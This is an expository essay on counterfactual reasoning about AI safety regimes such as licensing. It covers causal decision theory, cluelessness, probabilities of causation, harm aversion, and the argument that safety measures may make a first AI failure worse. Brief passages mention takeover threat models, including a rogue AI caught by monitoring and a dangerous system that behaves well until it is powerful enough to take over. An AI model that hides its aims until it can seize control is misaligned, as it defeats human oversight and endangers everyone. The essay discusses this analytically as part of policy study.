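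Engineers would face the same choice if they built the accident simulators that Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues discuss in *Anticipating the risks and benefits of counterfactual world simulation models*. Such a model would reconstruct a road accident in three dimensions from camera footage, sound recordings and witness statements, then replay it with something changed. A court might want to know whether the driver would have hit the pedestrian if he had driven more slowly. "But how slowly exactly?" Kirfel and colleagues ask. The model could slow the car to the speed limit, or to the speed at which people normally drive or should drive. It could also try several reductions, such as 5, 10 and 15 miles per hour, and report how often the accident still happens. Engineers can test the reconstruction by withholding one camera's footage and checking whether the model reproduces it, but they can't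 test the slower replays this way because there is no footage of the accident at a lower speed.

Hájek argues that adding more detail doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose you help an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub. You can choose to go to the pub, but you could do it in countless ways, which might lead to very different futures. Arriving at 24 seconds and 17 milliseconds past 6:03 is far more specific, but you can't choose to do that, because nobody can time their arrival so precisely. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness. He thinks no level of detail avoids both problems. You might manage to arrive within a particular second, but that still leaves many futures open.

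Even your exact arrival time would describe only a tiny part of the world, and what happens later also depends on the rest. Hájek objects to holding the rest as it actually was, because every action slightly disturbs the surrounding electromagnetic field and the disturbance spreads at the speed of light, so less stays unaffected than people assume. A legislator has the same difficulty on a larger scale. She can vote for a licensing rule, but she can't choose every detail of the world that follows, such as which inspector notices a particular fault and when.

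### Averaging over what depends on what

People who have to choose without knowing which world will result can use causal decision theory. This means choosing the option with the highest expected value, based on what each option would cause rather than what choosing it would indicate. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if he expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. People who take only the closed box tend to end up richer, but causal decision theorists take both because their choice can't change what is already inside. Similarly, licensing that follows an accident indicates danger without causing it.

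Philosophers have formulated the theory in several ways. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, credits Gibbard and Harper (1978) with the first in-depth presentation of a version based on counterfactuals. They weight the value of each outcome O by the probability that O would happen if one chose option A:

U(A) = Σ P(if A were chosen, O would happen) × V(O).

Lewis published his own version in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He divided the possibilities into dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies how the things the chooser cares about depend on what she does. If K is such a hypothesis and V(AK) is the value of choosing A when K is true, then

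U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(AK).

For licensing, the hypotheses might be that the rule would lead to strict enforcement, weak enforcement or development abroad. With the supporter's probabilities, the formula again gives an average reduction of 5 points. Comparing only the pair with weak enforcement amounts to giving that hypothesis a probability of 1.

Even Lewis did not evaluate decisions by a single closest world. *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory* explains that he denied that there is always a fact about which outcome an option would have, though he accepted that there are facts about what the chances would be. Pearl's formula for expected utility, Σ P(Y_x = y)U(y), also averages the utilities of possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and he identifies it with causal decision theory.

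The versions differ in how one supposes that an option is chosen, as *Confession of a causal decision theorist* sets out. Evidential decision theorists treat the choice as news and update their probabilities on it. Among causal decision theorists, Gibbard and Harper ask what would happen if one chose the option, while followers of Lewis suppose the choice separately under each dependency hypothesis. Dorst argues that, on a plausible interpretation, Gibbard and Harper's version agrees with evidential decision theory. All of these methods need probabilities, and avoiding them was the main attraction of comparing a single pair of worlds.

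### Small changes spread

Two worlds differ more and more after the point of divergence, however carefully someone matches them. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. She and the old lady then reach every later point of their journeys at a different time, which delays or speeds up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, does different things and meets different people. The number of people affected grows with each generation.

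A vote on AI licensing immediately changes the evening plans of hundreds of people. Within a few decades, the world with the rule and the world without it will have different young engineers and voters, and eventually different governments.

This weakens the argument for the single pair. The two worlds still differ only in the rule and its consequences, but the consequences now include almost everything. Suppose a reckless engineer causes a catastrophe in 2070 in the world with the rule, and his parents never met in the other world. The rule then caused the catastrophe in the counterfactual sense, but we learn nothing about licensing from this, since holding the same vote ten minutes later might also have kept his parents from meeting. A researcher with a good enough simulator could test for this by adding a third world, in which the rule passes ten minutes later. If the two worlds with the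 rule differ from each other as much as they differ from the world without it, we can learn little about the rule from the original pair.

In the variance formula, ρ falls over time. With σ = 10, the variance of the difference is 20 at the start, when ρ is 0.9, and rises to 100 when ρ reaches 0.5. When ρ reaches 0, the variance is 200, and the matched pair is no more informative than two independent worlds.

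The philosopher James Lenman used similar facts in 2000 to argue against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. According to MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, he argues that many of the most morally significant actions affect which people come to exist, and that many apparently trivial actions help to cause actions that do. On his account, such actions normally have massive effects that nobody can trace, so the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. If Lenman is right, we have almost no idea which acts have the best consequences, or which safety regimes do.

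Greaves rejects the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's reassuring suggestion that an act's effects die away like ripples on a pond, because the effects of a different child being born do not. She also rejects the answer that good and bad effects cancel out. Some do, but the theory of random walks shows that their total still tends to move further from zero as effects accumulate. Suppose an act has a foreseeable benefit of 10 units and 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1. The standard deviation of the sum of the unforeseeable effects is √10,000, or 100, so the act turns out better overall only about 54% of the time.

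Greaves answers that unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation, though not in fact. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If we give both stories the same probability, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and only the foreseeable benefit of 10 is left.

Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can lead to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you might give "red" and "not red" a probability of 1/2 each, or you might list ten colours and give red 1/10. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. People already depend on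 some restricted version when they trust medical trials, because the statistical reasoning behind trials usually starts from a neutral assumption about which treatments work. She thinks the stories about the dictator are so clearly symmetrical that the puzzle about books gives no reason to doubt the principle there. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, likewise concludes that "invisible high stakes" do not undermine ordinary judgments of expected value.

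Hájek uses a Galton board to reach a similar conclusion about objective chances. A Galton board is an upright board with rows of pegs, and balls falling through it bounce left or right until they land in bins at the bottom. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but many balls form a bell-shaped heap under the release point. If you move the release point left, the heap moves left too.

The board also shows why a single pair is unreliable. Suppose there are 100 rows of pegs, and we drop one ball from the original point and another from one bin further left. If the bounces are independent, the second ball lands to the left of the first only about 53% of the time, to the right about 42% of the time, and in the same bin otherwise. If both balls bounced the same way at every row, one pair would show the shift exactly. But a real ball that starts further left hits different pegs, so there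 may be no fact about how "the same" bounces would have gone.

### When the unforeseeable effects do not cancel

The argument from symmetry fails when there are reasons to expect long-term effects in a particular direction. In such cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there are reasons to think that one option will have systematically better long-term effects, reasons to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them.

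Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent, but preventing those deaths also affects population size, both directly and through the number of children people later choose to have. People disagree about whether a larger population would do harm or good, and the arguments on each side rest on different evidence. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't symmetric, and Greaves sees no reason to assume that they balance exactly.

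The same is true of many long-term arguments about licensing. Licensing might give researchers time to make AI safer, or it might protect the leading companies from competitors for decades. One can't give these effects equal weight just because it is hard to know which is larger.

Greaves suggests that in such cases a person might reasonably have a set of probability functions rather than one. Suppose licensing has a foreseeable effect of −5 points of risk, and its expected long-term effect ranges from −10 to +10 across the set. The total then ranges from −15 to +5. Among the rules Greaves considers for such cases, a liberal one permits an option unless some alternative is better on every function, so the legislator may vote either way. A restrictive one permits an option only if no alternative is better on any function, so neither vote is permissible. Hájek doubts that "clueless" is the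 right word here, because if a person's probabilities don't settle which option has the higher expected value, there may be nothing further for her to know.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Even if her distinction holds, averaging over more worlds won't settle a complex case, because the disagreement is about what weights to use. Comparing a single pair of worlds won't settle it either, because it leaves out every argument that happens not to apply in those two worlds.

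### When one pair is enough

Comparing a single pair of worlds is sound if the effect is about the same in every reasonably likely background, as it was for Joe's homework. It is also sound if the question concerns one particular background and the evidence establishes what it was, such as how fast a car was going and where the pedestrian stood. In either case, the regime must be specific enough that the differences between its remaining versions don't matter. The period must also be short enough that accidents of timing don't outweigh the regime's effects, and the model of how people respond must be roughly right. A new rule for inspecting aircraft might meet these conditions for a year or two, but decades of AI licensing almost certainly would not.

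When the conditions fail, matching is still useful if a researcher draws many backgrounds at random, compares the two worlds in each, and averages the differences. This keeps the reduction in noise without choosing the version based on similarity.

Comparing a single pair of worlds can also reveal a mechanism. Someone who works through the two worlds month by month might notice that companies close their testing teams, as in the earlier example. She won't learn how likely that is, but she could then investigate it by asking companies about their plans or checking what happened in other industries.

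One pair of worlds can also refute a universal claim. A realistic pair in which licensing leads developers to move abroad and the risk rises from 20% to 28% is enough to refute the claim that licensing always reduces risk. Likewise, the claim that one developer's restraint can never make a difference is false if there is a possible world where a competitor stops because the first developer did. These examples only have to be possible, so their probability doesn't matter. But the first example doesn't refute the weaker claim that licensing would probably reduce risk.

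## Does the way worlds are paired change the verdict?

In the model where a number u measured how hard AI is to control, licensing prevented a catastrophe in 5% of pairs of worlds and never caused one. That result relied on matching each world with licensing to the world without it that had the same u. A pairing is any rule that matches each world with the regime to one without it, such as choosing the most similar world. People who pair the worlds differently may disagree about how likely licensing is to prevent a catastrophe, but they will still agree about how much it lowers the average risk.

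### Why the average stays the same

Suppose a hundred men and a hundred women pair off for a dance. However they do it, the average height difference between partners is the men's average height minus the women's. But the number of couples in which the woman is taller depends on who dances with whom.

The same is true of worlds. As before, Y is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for none. Let p(a, b) be the probability, under some pairing, that Y(1) = a and Y(0) = b. Then

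E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = Σ (a − b) p(a, b) = Σ a p(a, b) − Σ b p(a, b)

= E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The last step works because summing p(a, b) over every value of b gives the probability that Y(1) = a, which is the same under every pairing. Summing over every value of a likewise gives the probability that Y(0) = b. So if the risk is 20% without licensing and 15% with it, the expected difference is −5 percentage points however the worlds are paired.

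### How often would licensing prevent a catastrophe?

Let b be the probability that licensing prevents a catastrophe, meaning that one happens without it but not with it. Let h be the probability that licensing causes one. Without licensing, the risk is 20%, and licensing prevents b of that, so a catastrophe happens in both worlds with probability 0.20 − b. The 15% risk with licensing consists of these catastrophes plus the ones it causes:

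(0.20 − b) + h = 0.15, so h = b − 0.05.

Since h can't be negative, b is at least 5%. Licensing also can't prevent more catastrophes than there would have been, so b is at most 20%, and h is at most 15%. Three pairings show the range:

| | Same luck in both worlds | Independent luck | Opposite luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing prevents a catastrophe | 5% | 17% | 20% |
| Licensing causes a catastrophe | 0% | 12% | 15% |
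| Catastrophe either way | 15% | 3% | 0% |
| No catastrophe either way | 80% | 68% | 65% |

If the outcomes are independent, b is 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17 and h is 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12. The last column could describe a rule that replaces one danger with another. For example, unlicensed AI might be catastrophic only if powerful models are cheap enough for careless companies to build, and licensed AI only if they are so expensive that one company gains a monopoly. No world has both problems, so licensing causes every catastrophe that occurs under it.

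Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general bounds. With P₀ for the risk without the regime and P₁ for the risk with it,

max(0, P₀ − P₁) ≤ b ≤ min(P₀, 1 − P₁).

They prove that these bounds are sharp, which means that nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions.

Even a perfect randomised trial could not show which of the table's three columns is right. In a trial on 20,000 planets, with half chosen by lot to adopt licensing, researchers would count about 1,500 catastrophes on the planets with licensing and 2,000 on the others. All three columns imply these counts. Researchers can never observe the same planet both with and without licensing, so adding planets would only make their estimates of the two risks, 15% and 20%, more precise.

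The most powerful extra assumption is that licensing never causes a catastrophe, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Then h is 0 and b is exactly 5%. But opponents of licensing often fear that it will cause harm, for example by driving development abroad, so they have no reason to accept this assumption.

Information about the background can also narrow the range. In the earlier example, licensing backfires in the 20% of backgrounds where the leading developer is exceptionally cautious. If the risk rises from 12% to 15% in those backgrounds and falls from 22% to 15% in the others, licensing must cause a catastrophe at least 3% of the time in the cautious backgrounds, or 0.6% overall, and prevent one at least 5.6% of the time overall. The upper bounds stay the same. Researchers can sometimes narrow the range further by combining a trial with data on what happens when people choose for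 themselves, or, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes, by using partial knowledge of what causes what.

The pairing matters most when people assign credit or blame. Suppose that whether a country adopts licensing has nothing to do with how dangerous its situation is. If a country has licensing and no catastrophe follows, the probability that licensing prevented one is b/0.85. This ranges from 6%, the earlier figure, to about 24%. If a catastrophe happens under licensing, the probability that licensing caused it is h/0.15, which could be anything from 0% to 100%.

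Courts face the same problem. They have often held someone responsible for a harm only if the exposure at least doubled the risk, because the exposure was then more likely than not necessary for the harm. Going without a licence raises the risk from 15% to 20%, a ratio of only 1.33. Yet if a catastrophe followed, the probability that licensing would have prevented it is b/0.20, or between 25% and 100%. For this reason, Tian and Pearl call the doubling rule conservative.

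### Giving extra weight to harm

Some people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first of two treatments cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, but half of those killed by the second would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10% of patients while the first harms none. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first.

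They define harm by comparing how well off someone is with how well off she would have been under a default action, such as no treatment. If she would have been better off, the shortfall counts as harm, and if she would have been worse off, the gain counts as benefit. They prove that

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm.

Someone who maximises expected utility accepts any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. A harm-averse person maximises benefit minus w times harm, where the weight w is greater than 1.

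For licensing, the choice of pairing can then reverse the verdict. With w = 2, licensing scores 5 − 0 = 5 if both worlds have the same luck, 17 − 24 = −7 if their luck is independent, and 20 − 30 = −10 if it is opposite. In general, since b = h + 0.05, licensing is worthwhile only if

h < 0.05/(w − 1).

A legislator who counts the catastrophes she causes twice would have to know that h is below 5%, but from the two risks she can conclude only that it is between 0% and 15%.

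Richens and colleagues apply their method to aripiprazole, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. In the model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90% and the drug's benefit by only 2%. The trials alone don't show this result. It also depends on the model's assumption that a patient's individual response and random variation stay the same whatever the dose. This assumption determines how worlds with different doses are paired.

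### Is there a fact about the pairing?

The statistician Philip Dawid has argued since 2000 that causal inference doesn't need counterfactuals. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, apply his view to medicine. They consider a patient with a 49% chance of recovering if treated and a 21% chance if not. The probability that he would recover only if treated is between 28% and 49%, and the probability that he would recover only if untreated is between 0% and 21%. Dawid and Senn think the doctor can ignore both ranges. In their view, she should treat him because 49% is more than 21%, and any other rule based on the same information would lead to fewer recoveries among patients like him.

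Their other argument, which resembles Hájek's about the untossed coin, is that unless the world is deterministic, nothing determines what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug. Even in a deterministic world, events after the treatment might affect the result. If they are right, there may be no pairing to discover, and the 12% and 15% in the table may not be probabilities of anything.

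Dawid and Senn's ethical argument won't persuade someone who is averse to causing harm, because she rejects its goal of maximising recoveries. But it does show that her aversion can increase risk. If she assumes independent luck and gives harm double weight, she turns down licensing and accepts 5 more points of risk.

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) gives an example in which chance makes it look absurd to weigh harm more heavily than benefit. You have to play with either the default gun, which kills with probability 1/6, or another that kills with probability 1/7. If the outcomes are independent, switching saves your life with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills you with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Someone who counts harm twice as heavily as benefit would therefore keep the deadlier gun. She would even object to exchanging a gun for an identical one, because that too would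 "kill" her in some cases and "save" her in equally many.

Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the guns with two antidotes for a snakebite. One fails in the sixth of the population with a certain genetic condition, and the other fails in the seventh with a different, statistically independent one. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but here each patient's genes determine how the outcomes under the two options are paired. Changing the antidote would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, so a doctor might have some reason to hesitate. For the guns, they propose averaging over the spin of the cylinder before comparing the options. Everyone's chance of survival then rises from 5/6 to 6/7, so switching harms nobody.

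Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend preferences that depend on both outcomes. Critics had said that such preferences violate the standard axioms of rational choice, which require, for example, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Koch and colleagues prove that the preferences can satisfy the axioms if one describes each option by what would happen under every option, not just by its own result. They also apply the roulette figures to a judge who can release defendants or impose cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest in 14% of cases but cause one in 12%, and a judge who is especially reluctant to do harm through state coercion might still reasonably release the defendants.

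This answers the charge of incoherence, but nobody can act on a preference without knowing the relevant probabilities. Koch and colleagues report that, without further assumptions, researchers can estimate the expected value of such preferences only if those preferences are additive, meaning the value of each outcome doesn't depend on which outcome it is paired with. With only two options, an additive preference always leads to the same choice as some ordinary preference that ignores the other world. So in a yes-or-no vote on licensing, a legislator's aversion to causing harm either makes no distinctive difference to how she should vote or depends on how outcomes are paired, which data on the two risks can't reveal.

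Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, proposes a compromise. He agrees with Dawid that the world need not be deterministic, but he thinks counterfactuals can still have probabilities. He argues that if a causal model includes every relevant cause and some chance remains, that chance should be independent between the two worlds. Real shared causes would then determine part of how the worlds are paired, and independence would determine the rest.

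For example, suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the risk of catastrophe is 36% without licensing and 27% with it. If it is easy, the risks are 4% and 3%, so the averages are still 20% and 15%. If everything else is pure chance, licensing prevents a catastrophe with probability 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.97, or about 15%, and causes one with probability about 10%. Each further cause discovered could change these figures. Beckers admits that it may be very hard to establish that a model is complete, except for systems people have built, such as computer programs. We understand an international licensing regime much less well than a program.

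Even on his account, it isn't obvious that the 10% should count as harm in the sense that concerns doctors, because it comes from chance, as with the guns. The case for extra caution would be stronger if licensing predictably moved danger from one group to another, such as from citizens of the country that adopts it to citizens of the country where developers go.

### Wanting to make a difference

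Wanting to make a difference usually doesn't conflict with wanting the world to be better, but *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that it can. A person who maximises the expected difference she makes compares each option with doing nothing, and the average outcome of doing nothing is the same number in every comparison. She therefore ranks her options exactly as someone who maximises the expected outcome does, and neither of them needs to pair worlds.

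The trouble starts when she dislikes risk in the difference she makes. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss, where higher numbers are better:

| | Heads | Tails | Difference from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 or 10 |
| Option C | 10 | 20 | 0 or 20 |

Options A and C both give a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of 20, so they are equally good for the world. They differ only in how their outcomes pair with those of doing nothing. Someone who is averse to risk in her own contribution prefers A, because it guarantees her a difference of 10. She would still prefer A if C's better outcome rose slightly above 20. But C would then stochastically dominate A, meaning that it would give at least as good a chance of reaching any level of goodness and a better chance of reaching the highest one. Greaves and colleagues think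 a purely benevolent person would always prefer the dominant option.

Groups of such people can do worse than any of them intended. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does some small harm, and a risky one, which has an equal chance of saving four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both men choose them, exactly one succeeds. Both men choose the safe project to be sure of making a difference, so together they save four lives and do the small harm twice. If both had chosen the risky project, they would certainly have saved four lives without the harm.

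This matters for safety regimes because their supporters rarely make a difference. A donor who pays for a campaign for licensing will probably change nothing, since the campaign may fail, and even if it succeeds, licensing probably won't change whether a catastrophe happens. If she is averse to risk in the difference she makes herself, she may prefer to buy bednets. Greaves and colleagues note that a different attitude, aversion to risk in how well the world goes, might strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes, though it could also weaken it.

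Greaves and colleagues consider a defence of difference-making preferences that appeals to the desire for a meaningful life. A donor who saves hundreds of children has done something significant, whereas one who gives the same amount to reduce a risk of extinction, and changes nothing, may feel that her sacrifice was for nothing. They accept that this makes the preference understandable, and they don't claim that acting on it is always wrong. But many such donors hope to find meaning by being benevolent, and it seems incoherent for those donors to look for it in choices that a benevolent person would reject.

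The defence seems strongest for someone who spends her own money and openly wants her own life to matter. It is much weaker for a legislator, because the people who bear the risk of her choice have no reason to accept a higher risk so that she can be surer that she made a difference.

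## Should whole paths be compared, or only the first disaster?

A development path can contain several disasters, and preventing an early one may change the later ones. So far, the outcome Y has usually recorded only whether a catastrophe happens. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne focus on how powerful AI will be when it first fails, which leads them to conclude that safety measures can increase expected harm. Unlike Yum's argument against easy alignment, theirs doesn't depend on malicious users.

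### The climber and the chalk

You are watching a rock climber, and you are certain she will fall before she reaches the top. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk. It would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. If she fell from four feet, she would only break a few bones, but a fall from much higher could kill her, so you shouldn't give her the chalk.

Cappelen and colleagues think AI safety measures may be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

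1. **Certain failure:** AI will suffer a safety failure. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse:** The more power you expect AI to have at its first failure, the worse you expect things to turn out overall.
3. **Comparison:** You expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if you provide safety measures than if you don't.
4. **Common decency:** If you expect an action to make things go worse, you shouldn't do it.

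The comparison premise is that we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails if we provide safety measures than if we don't. The getting-worse premise is that whichever option leads us to expect a more powerful AI at first failure also leads us to expect a worse world overall. So we should expect the world to be worse with safety measures, and providing them would violate common decency.

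The argument is about averages, so luck doesn't undermine it. Some high falls may end softly, depending on whether there are spikes or pillows on the ground, but high falls are still worse on average. The argument also doesn't apply to every technology. For example, locking your front door doesn't lead to more powerful burglars. Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether it applies to nuclear safety, where one accident might trigger others.

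There is some reason to think AI safety does work like chalk. In their paper on survival stories, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that as long as AI systems are safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful. Developers with perfect control over a system would also be tempted to give up a little control for a large gain in power.

### If failure is not certain

Suppose AI will certainly fail without safety measures and do 4 units of harm. With them, a failure would do 10 units of harm, but the chance of one is only 30%. The expected harm is then 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than 4, so we should provide the safety measures. They reduce expected harm whenever the chance of failure with them is below 4/10, or 40%, even though they make a failure two and a half times as bad.

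Failure may be uncertain without safety measures too. If p₀ and h₀ are the probability and size of a failure without them, and p₁ and h₁ are the same with them, the measures reduce expected harm if

p₁h₁ < p₀h₀, or equivalently h₁/h₀ < p₀/p₁.

For the licensing rule, p₀/p₁ is 20/15, or about 1.33. Licensing therefore reduces expected harm unless it makes a catastrophe more than a third worse. If the catastrophe would kill everyone either way, licensing may seem unable to make it worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if harm has a maximum, their argument stops applying once AI is powerful enough to cause that much harm. But they doubt there is a maximum, because an AI system could enslave and torture people forever.

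A small annual risk of failure that never falls makes failure nearly certain in the long run. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure in 500 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. But if the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the total chance of failure never exceeds about 9.5%. So the premise that failure is certain depends on whether safety improves fast enough for the risk to keep falling.

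It also matters which failures are certain. An event that kills 10,000 people is much easier to believe in than the end of humanity, which Cappelen and colleagues don't claim is certain. They suggest that a superintelligent AI might take as little notice of us as we take of ants. If only smaller failures are certain, safety measures could still be worthwhile because they might prevent the largest ones.

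### Can safety improve faster than danger?

Cappelen and colleagues use "optimism" for the view that safety measures can prevent failure. They say it isn't enough to expect fewer disasters, because AI will be more powerful by the time the next one happens. Optimists therefore need safety to improve faster than danger grows.

Their main reason for doubting this is that safety measures depend on "bottlenecks", such as regulators, programmers and the switches that cut the power, which can only be made so reliable. They also describe a "perfection barrier". Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and near-perfect safety requires this kind of precision, while doing damage does not. AI might improve safety, but it might equally help cause harm, and even if the two stay balanced on average, the balance will fluctuate. If Superman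 and his enemy Lex Luthor both keep getting stronger, disaster strikes the first time Luthor has the advantage, and the later that happens, the worse the disaster is.

The worry about bottlenecks is serious if the possible harm has no limit. If the annual risk can never fall below 0.1% but the harm doubles every few years, expected harm eventually doubles every few years too. But a limit on the reliability of each safeguard doesn't imply the same limit for all of them together. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail together one time in a million. If all three depend on the same inspector, however, the three together can't be more reliable than that inspector. We would need to look at actual safeguards to find out how much they depend on the same things. The dartboard is only an analogy, and Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their answers may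 rest on empirical assumptions that need more investigation.

Another response is mitigation, or reducing the damage a failure does, for example by putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation depends on the same fallible people and devices, and that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it. Anyone can make ripples by throwing a stone into a pond, but cancelling them out would take extraordinary precision, and some harms, such as death, can't be undone at all.

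They add that mitigation might affect when failures happen. If it makes some failures come earlier and others later, it can increase average damage even though the average time to failure stays the same. Suppose damage is the square of the number of years until AI fails. A failure after exactly five years does 25 units of damage. If failure is equally likely after two years or eight, the average time is still five years, but the average damage is (4 + 64)/2 = 34. In general, if T is the time to failure,

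E[T²] = (E[T])² + Var(T),

so greater variance means more damage. This is a cost of mitigation, but the benefits may be larger. In the example, mitigation would still be worthwhile if it reduced the damage of every failure by more than 9/34, or about 26%.

Cappelen and colleagues concede that a measure may be worthwhile if it both prevents and mitigates failures. Handles fixed to the rock face would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall. Climbing with handles "could be a great idea", they write, because the fall might do less harm despite the greater height. Some AI safety measures seem more like handles than chalk. For instance, a monitoring system that detects a rogue AI early and shuts it down could make failures both rarer and smaller.

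### The village, the town and the city

"Holists" object that the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save the village, but not the town or the city.

| | Deaths in the first attack | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| You do nothing | 2,000 | 432,000 |
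| You save the village | 30,000 | 430,000 |

Saving the village makes the first attack fifteen times as large, but 2,000 fewer people die overall, so you should clearly save it. Here the option with the worse first attack leads to the better world, so the getting-worse premise is false.

In this example, how bad the first failure is also depends on what counts as a failure. With a threshold of 10,000 deaths, the attack on the village doesn't count, so the first failure is the attack on the town whether or not you save the village. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, saving the village makes the first failure much worse. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of definition is "delicate", but the number of people who die doesn't depend on the definition.

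They reply that we can't be as certain about AI as we are about the terrorist. The destruction of the village might lead the town to improve its security. Saving the village would then lead to more expected deaths than it prevented if it raised the chance that the town was destroyed by more than 2,000/30,000, or about 6.7 percentage points. If it raised the risk to the city by the same amount as well, the threshold would be only 2,000/430,000, or less than half a percentage point.

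Their other reply is that if AI seems safe, it may attract more funding, and humanity may end sooner. Suppose the end is 40 years away. Preventing an accident that would kill 10,000 people adds at most 400,000 years of life. If preventing it also brings the end forward by a day, eight billion people lose a day each, or about 22 million years in total. But the same reasoning would strongly favour any safety measure that slowed AI down by a day.

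Both replies may be right, but they are about what happens later on the path, so neither supports judging a safety measure by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues agree that such cases need "careful holistic consideration".

### Accidents as warnings

The town's improved security is an example of learning from disaster. Some holists use the same idea to defend safety measures, arguing that if these make the first AI failure larger, people may learn more from it, just as a climber learns more from a broken ankle than from a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures that make one climb go worse will make every climb go worse. That answer assumes that what happens on one climb doesn't affect the next, which these holists deny. Some holists go further and expect the larger failure to end climbing for good. Cappelen and colleagues call this "somewhat naive" but admit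 they have no decisive argument against it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue against safety measures on the grounds that they can keep people from learning from smaller disasters. In their "Crucial Scenario", an AI system could destroy a small city in 2030, but a safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody intervenes, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned AI research in time.

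This argument compares two whole paths, and the stakes are very unequal. If the city has 100,000 people and the world has eight billion, saving the city increases expected deaths if it raises the chance of extinction by more than one in 80,000. Nobody can estimate such a small change in probability. Losing the city might instead make extinction more likely, for example if governments rushed to build military AI in response. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that any accident or near miss leads to a ban. They don't conclude that people should stop preventing accidents, but they think the argument gives some reason to prefer making companies pay for the harm their systems do over licensing those systems in advance, because licensing would prevent more accidents.

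The two arguments from learning are compatible. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that very small accidents probably wouldn't lead to a ban, while very large ones are less likely to happen and might leave nobody able to impose one. So a safety measure could help by turning a failure people would ignore into one they would act on, or do harm by preventing the only failure that would have alarmed them.

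Past disasters give only limited reason to rely on warnings. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents have made it harder to build reactors. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that air pollution kills about seven million people a year and cars kill over a million, yet countries have not banned cars or polluting devices in general. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths and, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, still did not lead to adequate prevention.

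People may also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* argues that people will treat a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. If so, anyone who wants accidents to lead to a ban has to persuade people of the danger before an accident happens.

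Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, accept that a ban may be necessary but object to relying on accidents to bring one about. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may turn out to be unnecessary. They expect people who profit from AI to dismiss a small accident as a technical fault, and they add that it is hard to use an accident to argue for safety if you did nothing to prevent it. They worry most that there may be no warning at all, because a dangerous system might behave well until it is powerful enough to take over. They suggest using anger about jobs lost to automation instead.

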